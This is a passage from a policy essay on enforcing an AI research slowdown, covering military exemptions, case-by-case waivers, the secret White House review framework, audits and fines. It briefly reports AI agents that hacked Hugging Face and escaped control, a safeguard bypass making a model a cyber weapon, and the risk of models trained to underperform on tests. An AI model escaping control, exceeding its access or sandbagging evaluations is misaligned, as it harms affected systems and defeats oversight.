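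If the exemption applies to the model, a company with a single military licence could put all its research into that model and its direct successors, and the cap would no longer restrict the company. A deployment lag would also fail, since the company's own researchers could use the exempt model on the day its training ended.

An exemption for the contract is narrower but still generous. If the regulator leaves the ministry's 200,000 chips out of the calculation, the company can use 15% of the other 800,000, or 120,000, for ordinary research. That brings its total to 320,000 chips, or 32% of its compute, more than twice the 15% cap. Better planning and programming would also improve the civilian product and speed up the company's own AI research. The contract could forbid the company to reuse the results, but the same engineers may work on both projects and would carry over what they learned.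 The company would also have a reason to seek more such contracts and to count its most useful experiments as work under them.

An exemption for a data centre covers only the chips at that site. Suppose the ministry's research must happen at a sealed government site, which holds 50,000 of the million chips. The company can use 15% of the remaining 950,000 for research, or 142,500, so its research can use at most 192,500 chips, about 19% of the total. A regulator could estimate the size of the site from chip deliveries and electricity use without learning what the chips compute.

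Government sites are fairly small by the industry's standards. Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory where OpenAI installed one of its models in 2025, has about 2,500 of Nvidia's combined processor and AI chips. The leading companies train single models on tens of thousands of chips. But a government could build a much larger site, and a law that exempted sites without limiting their size would give it a reason to do so. Staff who left an exempt site could also take its discoveries with them.

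Under an exclusive-purpose test like the EU's, the company's shared model would not be exempt, because it also serves civilians. The company might then train a separate model for the ministry. Training one from scratch would be expensive, so the company would probably train a copy of the shared model further on military tasks. Legislators would need to specify whether the exemption covered only this additional training. If it also covered the earlier training, the test would have the same weakness as an exemption for the model.

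### Military emissions in the climate treaties

Climate negotiators have already had to decide how an agreement that limits a whole economy should treat armed forces. In December 1997, industrial countries met in Kyoto to accept binding limits on greenhouse gases. The Pentagon feared the limits would constrain its operations and pressed the American delegation for protection. Stuart Eizenstat, who led the delegation, told the Senate in early 1998 that negotiators had worked with the armed forces to protect the position of the world's only superpower.

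The Kyoto conference excluded two kinds of emissions from countries' totals. The first was emissions from multilateral operations under the UN Charter, which states were to report separately. The second was emissions from fuel for international shipping and aviation, including much of the fuel that military ships and aircraft burned on journeys abroad. Emissions from bases and exercises at home still counted towards national limits. The United States, whose negotiators had obtained these concessions, signed the protocol in 1998 but never ratified it, so the treaty never bound its armed forces.

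The 2015 Paris Agreement contains no military exemption, but each state sets its own target, and the reporting rules allow it to merge confidential military data into broader categories. Many states publish little or nothing that outsiders could use. Parkinson and Cottrell (2022), in *Estimating the Military's Global Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, estimate that armed forces produce about 5.5% of world emissions, but they had to extrapolate from the few countries with usable figures.

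Gaps like these would damage an AI slowdown more than they damage a climate agreement. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect whoever emits it, so hiding a few per cent of emissions makes only a modest difference to the climate. But one secret project with a few per cent of a country's AI chips might overtake every developer that was keeping to the limit. The Kyoto rule for UN operations at least required countries to report emissions that they did not have to cut. Similarly, a defence ministry whose research was exempt from a slowdown could declare how many chips it had while keeping the nature of its work secret.

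### The dispute over a defence exemption

Supporters of an exemption can point out that inspection is itself a security risk. An auditor who sees a classified project learns what an army can do and perhaps where it is weak, and the risk is greater if the auditor is foreign. Congress applied this reasoning to chemical weapons when it let the president refuse inspections that might threaten national security. Supporters can add that a country that limits its own military research cannot be sure a rival will do the same. Armed forces also need to know what hostile AI systems could do to their networks, and may have to build and study dangerous systems to find out.

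Opponents reply that frontier models are general-purpose, so an exemption for defence would leave little for the rule to cover. The skills that help an army plan operations or find flaws in software are much the same as those that help a company automate its research. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded four leading US developers, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, contracts worth up to $200 million each. If a defence contract were enough for an exemption, all four could claim one. Chinese laboratories could do the same through China's armed forces, and neither government could tell from outside whether the other's exempt research was defensive.

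Much of the military case supports free use of AI more than it supports free research. An army that needs to protect its networks now needs the best model already available, and most of the proposed rules would let it have one. A research exemption helps it get a better model before its rivals do. That advantage would matter if the rivals refused to slow down, but if they had agreed to limits, it would give them a reason to leave the agreement. A sealed site of fixed size, with a declared number of chips, would preserve some capacity to study hostile systems without letting a government move its whole research programme there. Countries without such a site would still be reluctant to accept the arrangement, for much the same reason that many states resent the privileges of the five recognised nuclear powers.

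### What governments have been willing to limit

Governments are expanding military AI, and the United States is reorganising its forces to do so. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the 12th of the military's combatant commands, its highest operational headquarters (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). The command is meant to advance autonomous and robotic capabilities across the services (Trevithick, 2026, *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*). Two months later, an internal memo set deadlines for establishing it, and the Pentagon wants it to begin operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

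The command will be a large organisation with a mission to deploy more autonomous systems, and its leaders are likely to want an exemption from any rule that might slow them down. Its existence alone does not show that the Pentagon would resist a limit on frontier training, because many drones run on small models far below any compute threshold under discussion.

The UN talks on autonomous weapons in November 2026 offer more direct evidence because governments had to say what they would accept. They took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so a single state can block any proposal. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to start negotiating a binding protocol. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) cites a count by the campaign Stop Killer Robots,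 in which 98 states supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia said existing humanitarian law was sufficient.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft changed on the last night. Its publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, so the account is not neutral, but it is precise about the wording. At about two in the morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both terms. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was no longer in the draft.

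The states gave a group of experts two years to draft the instrument and postponed deciding whether it would be binding. The conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, defended this as a significant step forward after more than ten years of discussion. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, was more critical, saying that states had merely agreed to talk for a fourteenth year.

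The consensus rule made opposition look more widespread than it was, since most of the parties were ready to go further. For an AI slowdown, which states are willing matters more than how many. Two of the main military powers resisted binding limits on a fairly narrow class of weapons, and one of those powers is home to most of the leading frontier developers.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, is also narrow in what it covers. It defines such a weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. A binding treaty built on this definition would restrict the finished weapon, but armed forces could still train general-purpose models of any size, because a model falls under the definition only once someone makes it part of a weapon.

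## Licences and waivers granted case by case

A slowdown law with the same wording for every developer could still treat them unequally if officials can exempt individual companies. A licensing system bars companies from acting until an official agrees, while a waiver system applies a rule to everyone until an official lifts it for a particular applicant.

Applying takes time and money for lawyers, so large companies can apply more often and with better-prepared cases. The decision may lie with a technical agency or with the president's staff, who have other interests to weigh. Officials can use a vague test such as "national security" to justify either approval or refusal on the same facts. If they publish no reasons, a company they refuse cannot show that a rival in the same position got approval. Even if it could, that would help only if a court or another body could overrule the decision.

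American tariffs on Chinese goods provide some evidence that politics can influence case-by-case exemptions. From 2018, importers could ask the US Trade Representative to exclude a product from the tariffs. Fotak, Lee and colleagues, in *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, compared the decisions with the applicants' political donations. Companies that had donated to Republicans, who then held the White House, won exclusions more often, and those that had donated to Democrats won them less often. Donors may differ from other companies in ways the data don't capture, but every applicant faced the same tariff and the same formal procedure.

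### The pause on gain-of-function research

The US government has already paused one kind of research and decided the exceptions project by project. Gain-of-function experiments alter a pathogen in ways that can make it more dangerous, for example by helping it spread through the air. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) announced that federal agencies would give no new money to certain gain-of-function experiments while the government weighed their risks and benefits. The decision followed a series of accidents at federal laboratories.

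The pause covered work that could be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. Officials stopped projects under federal contracts but only asked researchers with existing grants to pause, according to guidance from HHS, the US health department. Privately funded laboratories could continue this work.

An NIH official expected the pause to affect about 18 projects, according to the minutes of the government's biosecurity advisory board, NSABB (2014). By then, NIH had sent clarifications to every researcher who had received a letter about it, because some had understood the pause too broadly. Officials then assessed case by case which experiments they could reasonably expect to make a virus more dangerous. The New York Times reported in December 2017 that the pause had initially stopped 21 projects and that NIH had since made exceptions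 for 10, five on influenza and five on MERS.

A project could resume if officials decided it fell outside the definition, or if the head of the funding agency found it urgently necessary for public health or national security. MERS researchers, for instance, wanted to adapt the virus to mice, which it does not normally infect, so they could test vaccines and drugs. That was a good reason for an exception, but individually reasonable decisions like this one can shrink a pause by about half.

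NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, and HHS began reviewing risky proposals through an expert panel. The funding agency chose which proposals went to the panel, and few did in the first years. HHS did not make the panel's members or reasoning public, so outside scientists could not check whether it treated similar experiments alike.

In May 2025, President Trump ordered a new pause on "dangerous" gain-of-function research and gave the White House science office 120 days to write a replacement policy. The office missed that deadline. In a notice carrying out the order, NIH (2025) ended support for such research by foreign institutions in "countries of concern" or in countries without adequate oversight, and suspended other projects.

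In 2025, staff at NIH's infectious disease institute listed projects that the order might cover, then removed those they judged it did not. NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, called this inappropriate and ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause, according to an NIH statement reprinted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. Case-by-case judgement had narrowed the earlier pause, but Memoli's instruction kept the new one broad.

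Frontier developers depend much less on federal grants than virologists do, so a government could not slow them down by withholding research money. It would need legal power over private companies, which it could exercise through a licensing system.

### Executive Order 14409 and its unpublished framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Its binding duties fall on federal agencies, which had 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency determines how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for reviewing these models. Under the framework, a developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other "trusted partners",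 which the government would help select.

The order does not authorise a mandatory licence, create rights that a company could enforce in court, or define "covered frontier model". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the review could have gaps if major developers decline to take part or officials define covered models too narrowly.

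Officials finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the contents, reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but does not clearly define either. It excludes open models, so a developer could avoid review by letting anyone download the model, even though nobody can recall a downloaded copy. The framework will probably also exempt companies with less advanced systems.

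The review could slow AI research a little. Axios reports that employees would have limited access to a model during the 30 days. If this applies to the developer's own researchers, the limit would act like a short deployment lag. However, officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, and researchers could have been using them for months by then.

Only the participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, know the details of the White House framework, according to AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. The commentary *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* points out that because the test is classified, other developers can find out whether their models are covered only by approaching the government. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White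 House to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy favours the largest laboratories while everyone else works without knowing the rules, as Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

The government has a good reason to keep the questions in its hacking test secret, because developers could otherwise train their models to do badly on them. That is a weaker reason to hide the definition of who should take the test.

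### Why critics call it licensing

Conner (2026) described the framework as part of a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, in mid-October, when the framework was still secret. Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), published by the Center for American Progress, gives the full argument. The government had shown in June what it could do to a company that refused a request, which gave other developers reason to take notice, even though no single step amounts to licensing.

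On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models worldwide within hours, as Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). The public could not use Fable 5 again until 30 June.

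Two weeks after the order, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The company objected to making such a process "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI sought permission for a broad launch, though no statute required it to, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved it.

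The criticism comes from the right as well as from the Center for American Progress, which is close to the Democratic Party. Adam Thierer of the libertarian R Street Institute used the phrase "de facto licensing regime" in Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) and expected something more arbitrary than the Biden administration's approach.

The evidence is less clear on whether officials singled out Anthropic unfairly. David Sacks said a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could turn the model into a cyber weapon. He said Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the tester had found a few minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also reveal. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict models with comparable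 hacking abilities. The Center for American Progress, however, accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

The government could have settled much of this by explaining its order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) notes that it published neither the order nor its reasons, and recommends public guidance on the threat and on whether other models might face the same treatment. Without that, outsiders couldn't tell whether Anthropic's model was more dangerous than others or the company just had a worse relationship with the administration. Voluntary review also gave the company little protection. British and American officials had both examined Fable 5 before its release, according to the think tank CEPA.

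The order's legal basis was also uncertain. Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs an export licence and takes effect without public consultation. Bloomberg obtained and published the letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries but applied the restriction to foreigners from every country. It also questions whether someone who sends a model a question and reads the answer has received an export.

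Anthropic had few good ways to appeal. The Export Control Reform Act shields most licensing decisions from the court review that federal agencies usually face. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and access to Fable returned a week later. Most lawsuits take far longer than that, so even a successful challenge would probably have come too late to prevent the damage.

The episode shows that the federal government can quickly stop public access to a frontier model. A slowdown would require similar power over training and internal research, and the letter to Anthropic largely did not restrict either.

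### Chip licences as something to trade

A government can lift a restriction in return for other benefits, as the United States did with licences to sell AI chips to China. In April 2025 the Commerce Department began to require a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. In August the administration agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue from Chinese sales.

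That December President Trump went further and announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, this time for a 25% share. The H200 is nearly six times as powerful as the H20, according to FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025). Just before the announcement, federal prosecutors had charged two businessmen over a ring that allegedly smuggled the same chip to China.

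The Commerce Department put the decision into effect with a rule in January 2026. Officials had previously refused licences by default for chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200, but under the rule they reviewed applications case by case. Exporters had to show that the sales would not cause shortages for American customers, and they could send China no more than half the volume of a chip that they sold in the United States.

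The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the administration collected the money through a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips entering the United States. The January rule required chips bound for China to undergo testing in an American laboratory, so H200s made in Taiwan had to enter the country and incur the tariff before going on to China.

FDD, a think tank that favours tight controls, calls the deal a concession that will strengthen China's armed forces and set a bad precedent for future talks. Supporters say such sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and give American chipmakers money for research. The administration may have judged that these benefits outweighed the drawbacks. However, each large sale reduces the American lead in compute, which shortens the time the United States could spend on an AI slowdown before China caught up.

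A revenue share also gives the government a financial reason to approve export licences. If Chinese customers wanted to buy $10 billion of chips, refusing the licences would cost the Treasury $2.5 billion at a 25% share. An agency that could bargain over waivers from a compute cap would have the same incentive, and a ban on payments might not remove it. Federal law already forbids Commerce to charge a fee for considering an export licence, but the government collected the revenue through a tariff instead.

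### Safety research and narrow AI

Many supporters of a slowdown want safety research to continue, since gaining time for it is one of their main aims. But an exemption for safety research would be easy to abuse, because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable.

An official who had to classify reinforcement learning from human feedback in advance as safety or capabilities research could have defended either label. The method trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed it partly for safety reasons. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) then applied it to a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, and people preferred that model's answers to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The method also made models more truthful, and it later helped turn them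 into popular products such as ChatGPT.

The transparent-safety proposal from Lifland and colleagues avoids this decision by relying on publication. Suppose a company may use 5% of its compute for capabilities research and 25% for safety, but diverts a fifth of the safety share to capabilities. Its capabilities compute would double to 10%. Under Greenblatt's formula, with labour held constant, software progress would be 2^0.45, or about 1.37, times as fast. The company would keep the whole gain if the work stayed secret, but publication would give much of it to competitors and help outsiders notice the most obvious abuses.

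Requiring a company to publish its research in exchange for a waiver does more to protect its rivals than to preserve the slowdown. Published capabilities research can speed up everyone who reads it, including developers in countries that have not agreed to slow down. A company might accept this condition if it cared more about reaching advanced AI soon than about beating its competitors. It would also keep some advantage, because it would see its results first and its staff would learn things that are not in the published code.

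Some real safety research is too dangerous to publish in full. A detailed account of how to defeat a model's safeguards would help attackers, and so would some tests of the information it can give about pathogens. Auditors who granted waivers to withhold such details could release them after a fixed delay and meanwhile publish the number of waivers each company had received, which would make favouritism easier to notice.

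An exception for narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task, would protect useful tools such as weather models and programs that predict protein shapes. Under a training threshold of 10^25 FLOP, most of them would need no exception. Even ESM3, a large protein model from EvolutionaryScale, took only about 1.07×10^24 FLOP to train. But that is slightly more than the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed treaty would permit, so regulators enforcing a strict slowdown would have to decide how to treat such models.

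"Narrow" is a poor test for exempting a model. A model that only writes software is narrow in one sense, yet it could do more to speed up AI research than a general chatbot. Many specialised systems also begin as general models that a company trains further for one field. A law could instead list the permitted outputs, such as weather forecasts and protein structures, and exclude any model that writes code or ordinary language. The list would omit useful inventions that nobody had foreseen, so somebody would need the power to add them.

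### Fixed rules compared with discretion

*Rules versus Standards* (1992), by the legal scholar Louis Kaplow, compares precise rules with general standards that officials interpret later. A rule takes more work to write, because legislators must settle the details in advance, while a standard takes more work to apply. Rules are therefore more efficient when many people often face the same situation. Frontier AI has only a few developers, and their methods change quickly, so on these grounds alone there is a fair case for discretion.

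The risk of favouritism is a stronger reason to prefer rules. There are so few developers that an official deciding a case knows which company will gain and which rivals will lose, and the decision may be worth billions of dollars. A compute cap leaves less room for favouritism than a test such as "unacceptable risk", which officials can apply fairly only if they have both technical skill and political independence. The letter to Anthropic gives little reason to assume they have either.

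Even critics of the current system want the government to keep some discretion. Days before Anthropic received the letter, Amodei proposed that the government be able to block dangerous models, with protection against political favouritism. Conner would let Congress give the president temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) adds that the government lacks proportionate remedies, so it resorts to emergency export controls or private pressure when it finds a security problem.

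Legislators could set the slowdown's main limit in law and allow waivers only for listed reasons. Each decision would have a deadline and a published explanation, and each waiver would have an expiry date. Legislators could also extend every waiver automatically to all companies in the same position. Officials could not then favour one developer without helping its competitors, but each waiver would weaken the slowdown more than a waiver for a single company would.

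## How regulators would detect and punish violations by companies

A slowdown law that covers the right developers and allows few waivers will still fail if nobody notices when a company exceeds the limit. American and European AI laws require developers to report on themselves, but legislators wrote those rules mainly to uncover accidents and poor safety practices. A company could exceed a compute cap without causing an accident, and the only evidence would then come from its staff and internal records.

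### What developers report

Ziosi and colleagues describe California's SB 53 as a "trust but verify" law. Companies design their own methods of managing risk and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims. Companies used to make such commitments voluntarily, but Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that they are now legal duties with penalties.

The central duty is to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk. The bill text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading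 control. Rapid progress alone does not meet this definition. According to Mowshowitz, AB 1, the California bill to strengthen SB 53, would change that by treating recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI, as a catastrophic risk.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The deadline is 15 days, or 24 hours in some cases, according to the law firm ZwillGen. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours, and the EU's AI Act requires providers of the riskiest models to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

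These reports would rarely reveal a breach of a slowdown, since they depend on something going wrong. The monthly reports under SB 27, California's slowdown bill, would be more useful because developers would have to disclose how they divide their compute even if nothing had gone wrong. Developers would also have to publish the results of surveys asking staff how much AI speeds up their work.

A company that disguised a large research programme would need many engineers to run it, and any of them could tell the authorities. SB 53 forbids developers to stop employees from disclosing a danger to the public or a violation of the law, but it protects only those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. That might not include an engineer who schedules training runs. AB 1 would strengthen these protections, though Newsweek does not specify which employees would benefit.

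### Who checks the figures

An earlier draft of California's SB 53 required annual outside audits, delayed to give an auditing industry time to develop, but the final law does not require them. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by technology companies weakened the bill. Illinois will become the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). New York's law has no equivalent requirement.

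California has since begun to prepare for audits. A bill on independent AI assessments became law on 9 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*. Under the bill, a new commission would write standards for AI auditors, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, but lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

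The European Commission's AI Office already has stronger powers over general-purpose models. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from a provider and, if they are insufficient, evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so. It can also require access to the model, including its source code. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation by warning the office about a model. For regulators to enforce a slowdown, legislators would have to extend these powers to the research that the AI Act largely exempts.

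SB 27 would not require independent verification until 1 October 2028, 18 months after the compute cap takes effect, according to Lifland and colleagues' analysis of the bill's text. They add that the regulator could not audit companies before then. If their forecasts are right, AI will have surpassed human AI researchers before anyone has to check a compute report.

During those 18 months, California's attorney general could still subpoena a company's records, but would first need some idea of what to look for. The legislature could also require companies to preserve their computing logs so that the first verifiers could check those from 2027. A company that filed a false report could then be caught later, although it would already have used the extra research.

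An auditor checking a compute report would have to look for two kinds of deception. A company could leave some chips out, which the auditor could discover by comparing the report with chip purchases, cloud bills and electricity use. It could also declare all its chips but label capabilities research as safety work or customer service. To detect that, the auditor would have to examine what the chips had run.

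Auditors could detect mislabelled computing jobs by sampling. Suppose a company has mislabelled 5% of its jobs. If an auditor inspects 60 jobs at random and recognises every false label, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. A company might hide its research in a few very large jobs, so the auditor should make a job's chance of selection proportional to the compute it used. The method fails if the company can edit the list of jobs before the auditor sees it.

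### Why the choice of measure matters

SB 27 lets each developer choose how to count operations, so even an honest audit could produce unequal results. Chips perform more operations per second when each number has fewer digits, and this speedup is larger on newer chips.

Suppose a company has equal numbers of old and new chips, keeps them all busy, and uses the old ones only for research and the new ones only for other work. If it counts high-precision operations, and each new chip performs twice as many of these as an old one, research takes up 1/(1 + 2), or 33%, of its compute. If it instead counts operations at the lowest precision each chip supports, a new chip might perform six times as many as an old one, and the same research would take up 1/(1 + 6), or 14%.

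The first figure would exceed a 15% cap, while the second would comply. A competitor that has only one kind of chip and uses a third of its chips for research would report 33% under either method. The state could reduce the first company's advantage by requiring every company to use the same method. It would have to revise the method as chips changed, but each revision would apply to all companies at once.

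### Evaluators inside the companies

Some frontier developers have started to admit outside assessors voluntarily. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six people from the nonprofit METR employee-like access. The company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

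OpenAI described its own arrangement a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) and agreed a scope of work with each. They publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Redactions could make it hard for outside evaluators to enforce a compute cap. A company has good reason to hide the details of a training method. It may also regard how it divides its compute as a trade secret, but evaluators would need that information to judge whether it had kept to the cap. A law could let companies redact the public report while giving regulators the full version.

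Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large American banks. The comparison describes METR's access better than its authority. Federal law entitles bank examiners to see a bank's records, and the bank cannot end their visit. Their agencies can order a bank to change its practices and can remove its executives. METR has none of these powers, and Anthropic can end the arrangement. But METR can publish its findings, while bank examiners must keep most of theirs confidential.

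Years of close contact can also make examiners too trusting. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision of banks. Beim's 2009 report found that supervisors deferred too much to the banks. An evaluator whose access depends on a company's goodwill has even more reason to avoid confrontation.

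AB 1 would legally require embedded evaluation. Newsweek reports that the state would assign evaluators to large frontier developers, so a company could not choose the most lenient one. Developers would also have to assess and address severe threats, including recursive self-improvement, before using a model internally or releasing it. The bill would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development, according to *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026).

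An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that auditors report more accurately when the companies they audit don't choose or pay them. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how the state tried a different system on a random group of plants. The state assigned their auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, when 59% did. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

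The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from assignment alone. Repeating a pollution measurement is also easier than repeating a judgement about whether an AI experiment counts as safety research. Still, the experiment supports AB 1's approach over letting each developer choose and pay its own auditor. It also suggests that California should have a second team recheck some of the evaluators' work.

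### Who can investigate and sue

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 for allegedly failing to secure and monitor its models during tests. The suit concerns the AI agents that hacked Hugging Face and other systems. Focal News reports that OpenAI later acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of models or they accessed outside networks. Bonta is also investigating xAI's chatbot Grok, and White reports that his office is monitoring compliance with SB 53.

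The lawsuit shows that California is willing to act against one of the largest developers, but the case began with a break-in that affected other organisations. If a company used 25% of its compute for research under a 15% cap, nobody outside it would be so obviously harmed. An investigation would more likely begin with an auditor, an employee or an odd figure in a monthly report.

Only the attorney general could enforce SB 27, as is already the case for SB 53's main duties. This prevents competitors from harassing one another with lawsuits, but a company would be exempt in practice if the attorney general lacked the staff or the political will to sue. The federal Clean Air Act reduces this risk by letting private citizens sue polluters when the government does not act. A slowdown law could do the same, though outsiders would struggle to gather evidence from inside a data centre.

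Courts can issue injunctions as well as impose fines. An injunction under SB 27 might order a company to shut down a research programme or admit an auditor. A company that disobeyed would be in contempt of court and could face further penalties. In Europe, the Commission can require a provider to reduce a model's risks, restrict access to it or withdraw it from the market.

AB 1 would let the Office of Emergency Services suspend a model's training, use or release by emergency order, before a trial. An order could stop a violation early enough to matter, whereas a fine might come years later. This power would carry some of the same risks as the federal letter that shut down Anthropic's Fable 5, so a company would need a quick way to challenge an order.

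### When a fine deters a company

The economist Gary Becker explained the basic logic of deterrence in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if the expected penalty is greater than the gain from breaking it. If *p* is the probability that regulators detect and punish a violation, *F* the fine and *G* the gain, the condition is:

*p* × *F* > *G*

Suppose a company could earn an extra $2 billion by exceeding its research cap and has a 30% chance of getting caught. To deter the company, the fine would have to exceed $2 billion / 0.3, or about $6.7 billion. SB 53 sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation, so the expected penalty would be only $300,000. Even if detection were certain, the company could pay the fine and keep almost all of the gain.

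New York's maximum is also $1 million for a first violation. Fines of this size may be enough to make a company publish a document, since publishing is cheap and ignoring the law would be embarrassing. They would be far too low to enforce a rule that costs companies billions of dollars to obey.

SB 27 would allow much larger fines. For each violation, a court could fine a company up to $1 million a day or a percentage of its global annual revenue per day, whichever is greater. The bill leaves the percentage blank. In the example above, $1 million a day for 200 days would come to $200 million, an expected cost of $60 million. If the percentage were 0.1% and the company had $40 billion in revenue, the fine would be $40 million a day, or $8 billion over the 200 days. The expected cost would be $2.4 billion, enough to deter the violation. At 0.05%, it would be $1.2 billion, too little to deter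 it.

A fine based on revenue deters some companies less than others. A well-funded laboratory with only $1 billion in revenue would pay $1 million a day at the 0.1% rate, yet it might gain as much from a research breakthrough as a rival with higher revenue. The EU's fines for providers of general-purpose models have the same weakness, because the maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Legislators could partly correct this by basing the maximum on revenue or research spending, whichever is greater.

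Fines can rise only so far, because the US Constitution forbids excessive fines and a company cannot pay more than it has. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019) that the constitutional limit also applies to the states. Improving detection is often better than raising fines. If auditors raised the chance of catching the company from 30% to 90%, the necessary fine would fall from $6.7 billion to about $2.2 billion.

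A court could also take away part of the gain. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made the photo company Everalbum delete facial recognition models it had developed using users' photos without proper consent. If a court ordered an AI developer to delete a model that accounted for $1.5 billion of the $2 billion gain, the fine in the first example would need to exceed only about $5.2 billion. But the researchers would still remember what they had learned from building the model, so a court could not fully return the developer to its earlier position.

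Shareholders ultimately pay a company's fine, while the executives who approved the violation may already have received their bonuses. The threat of personal penalties, such as prison or a ban from the industry, affects those executives directly. SB 27 contains no criminal penalties, and Lifland and colleagues worry that its civil penalties might be too weak. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026) describes a separate proposal for criminal liability when a developer's models escape human control, but this would not necessarily apply to an executive who deliberately exceeded a compute cap.

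Becker's condition also assumes that the company expects to be punished. A developer might believe that the first company to automate AI research will gain an overwhelming advantage or become too important for the government to punish. No realistic fine would deter such a developer, so regulators would have to discover the violation early and stop it.

### How Volkswagen passed its tests

Volkswagen cheated on American emissions tests for more than six years. Starting with its 2009 models, it sold diesel cars with software that could recognise an official test. Laboratories ran the cars on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds, with the steering wheel almost still. When the software detected these conditions, it turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, it reduced them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

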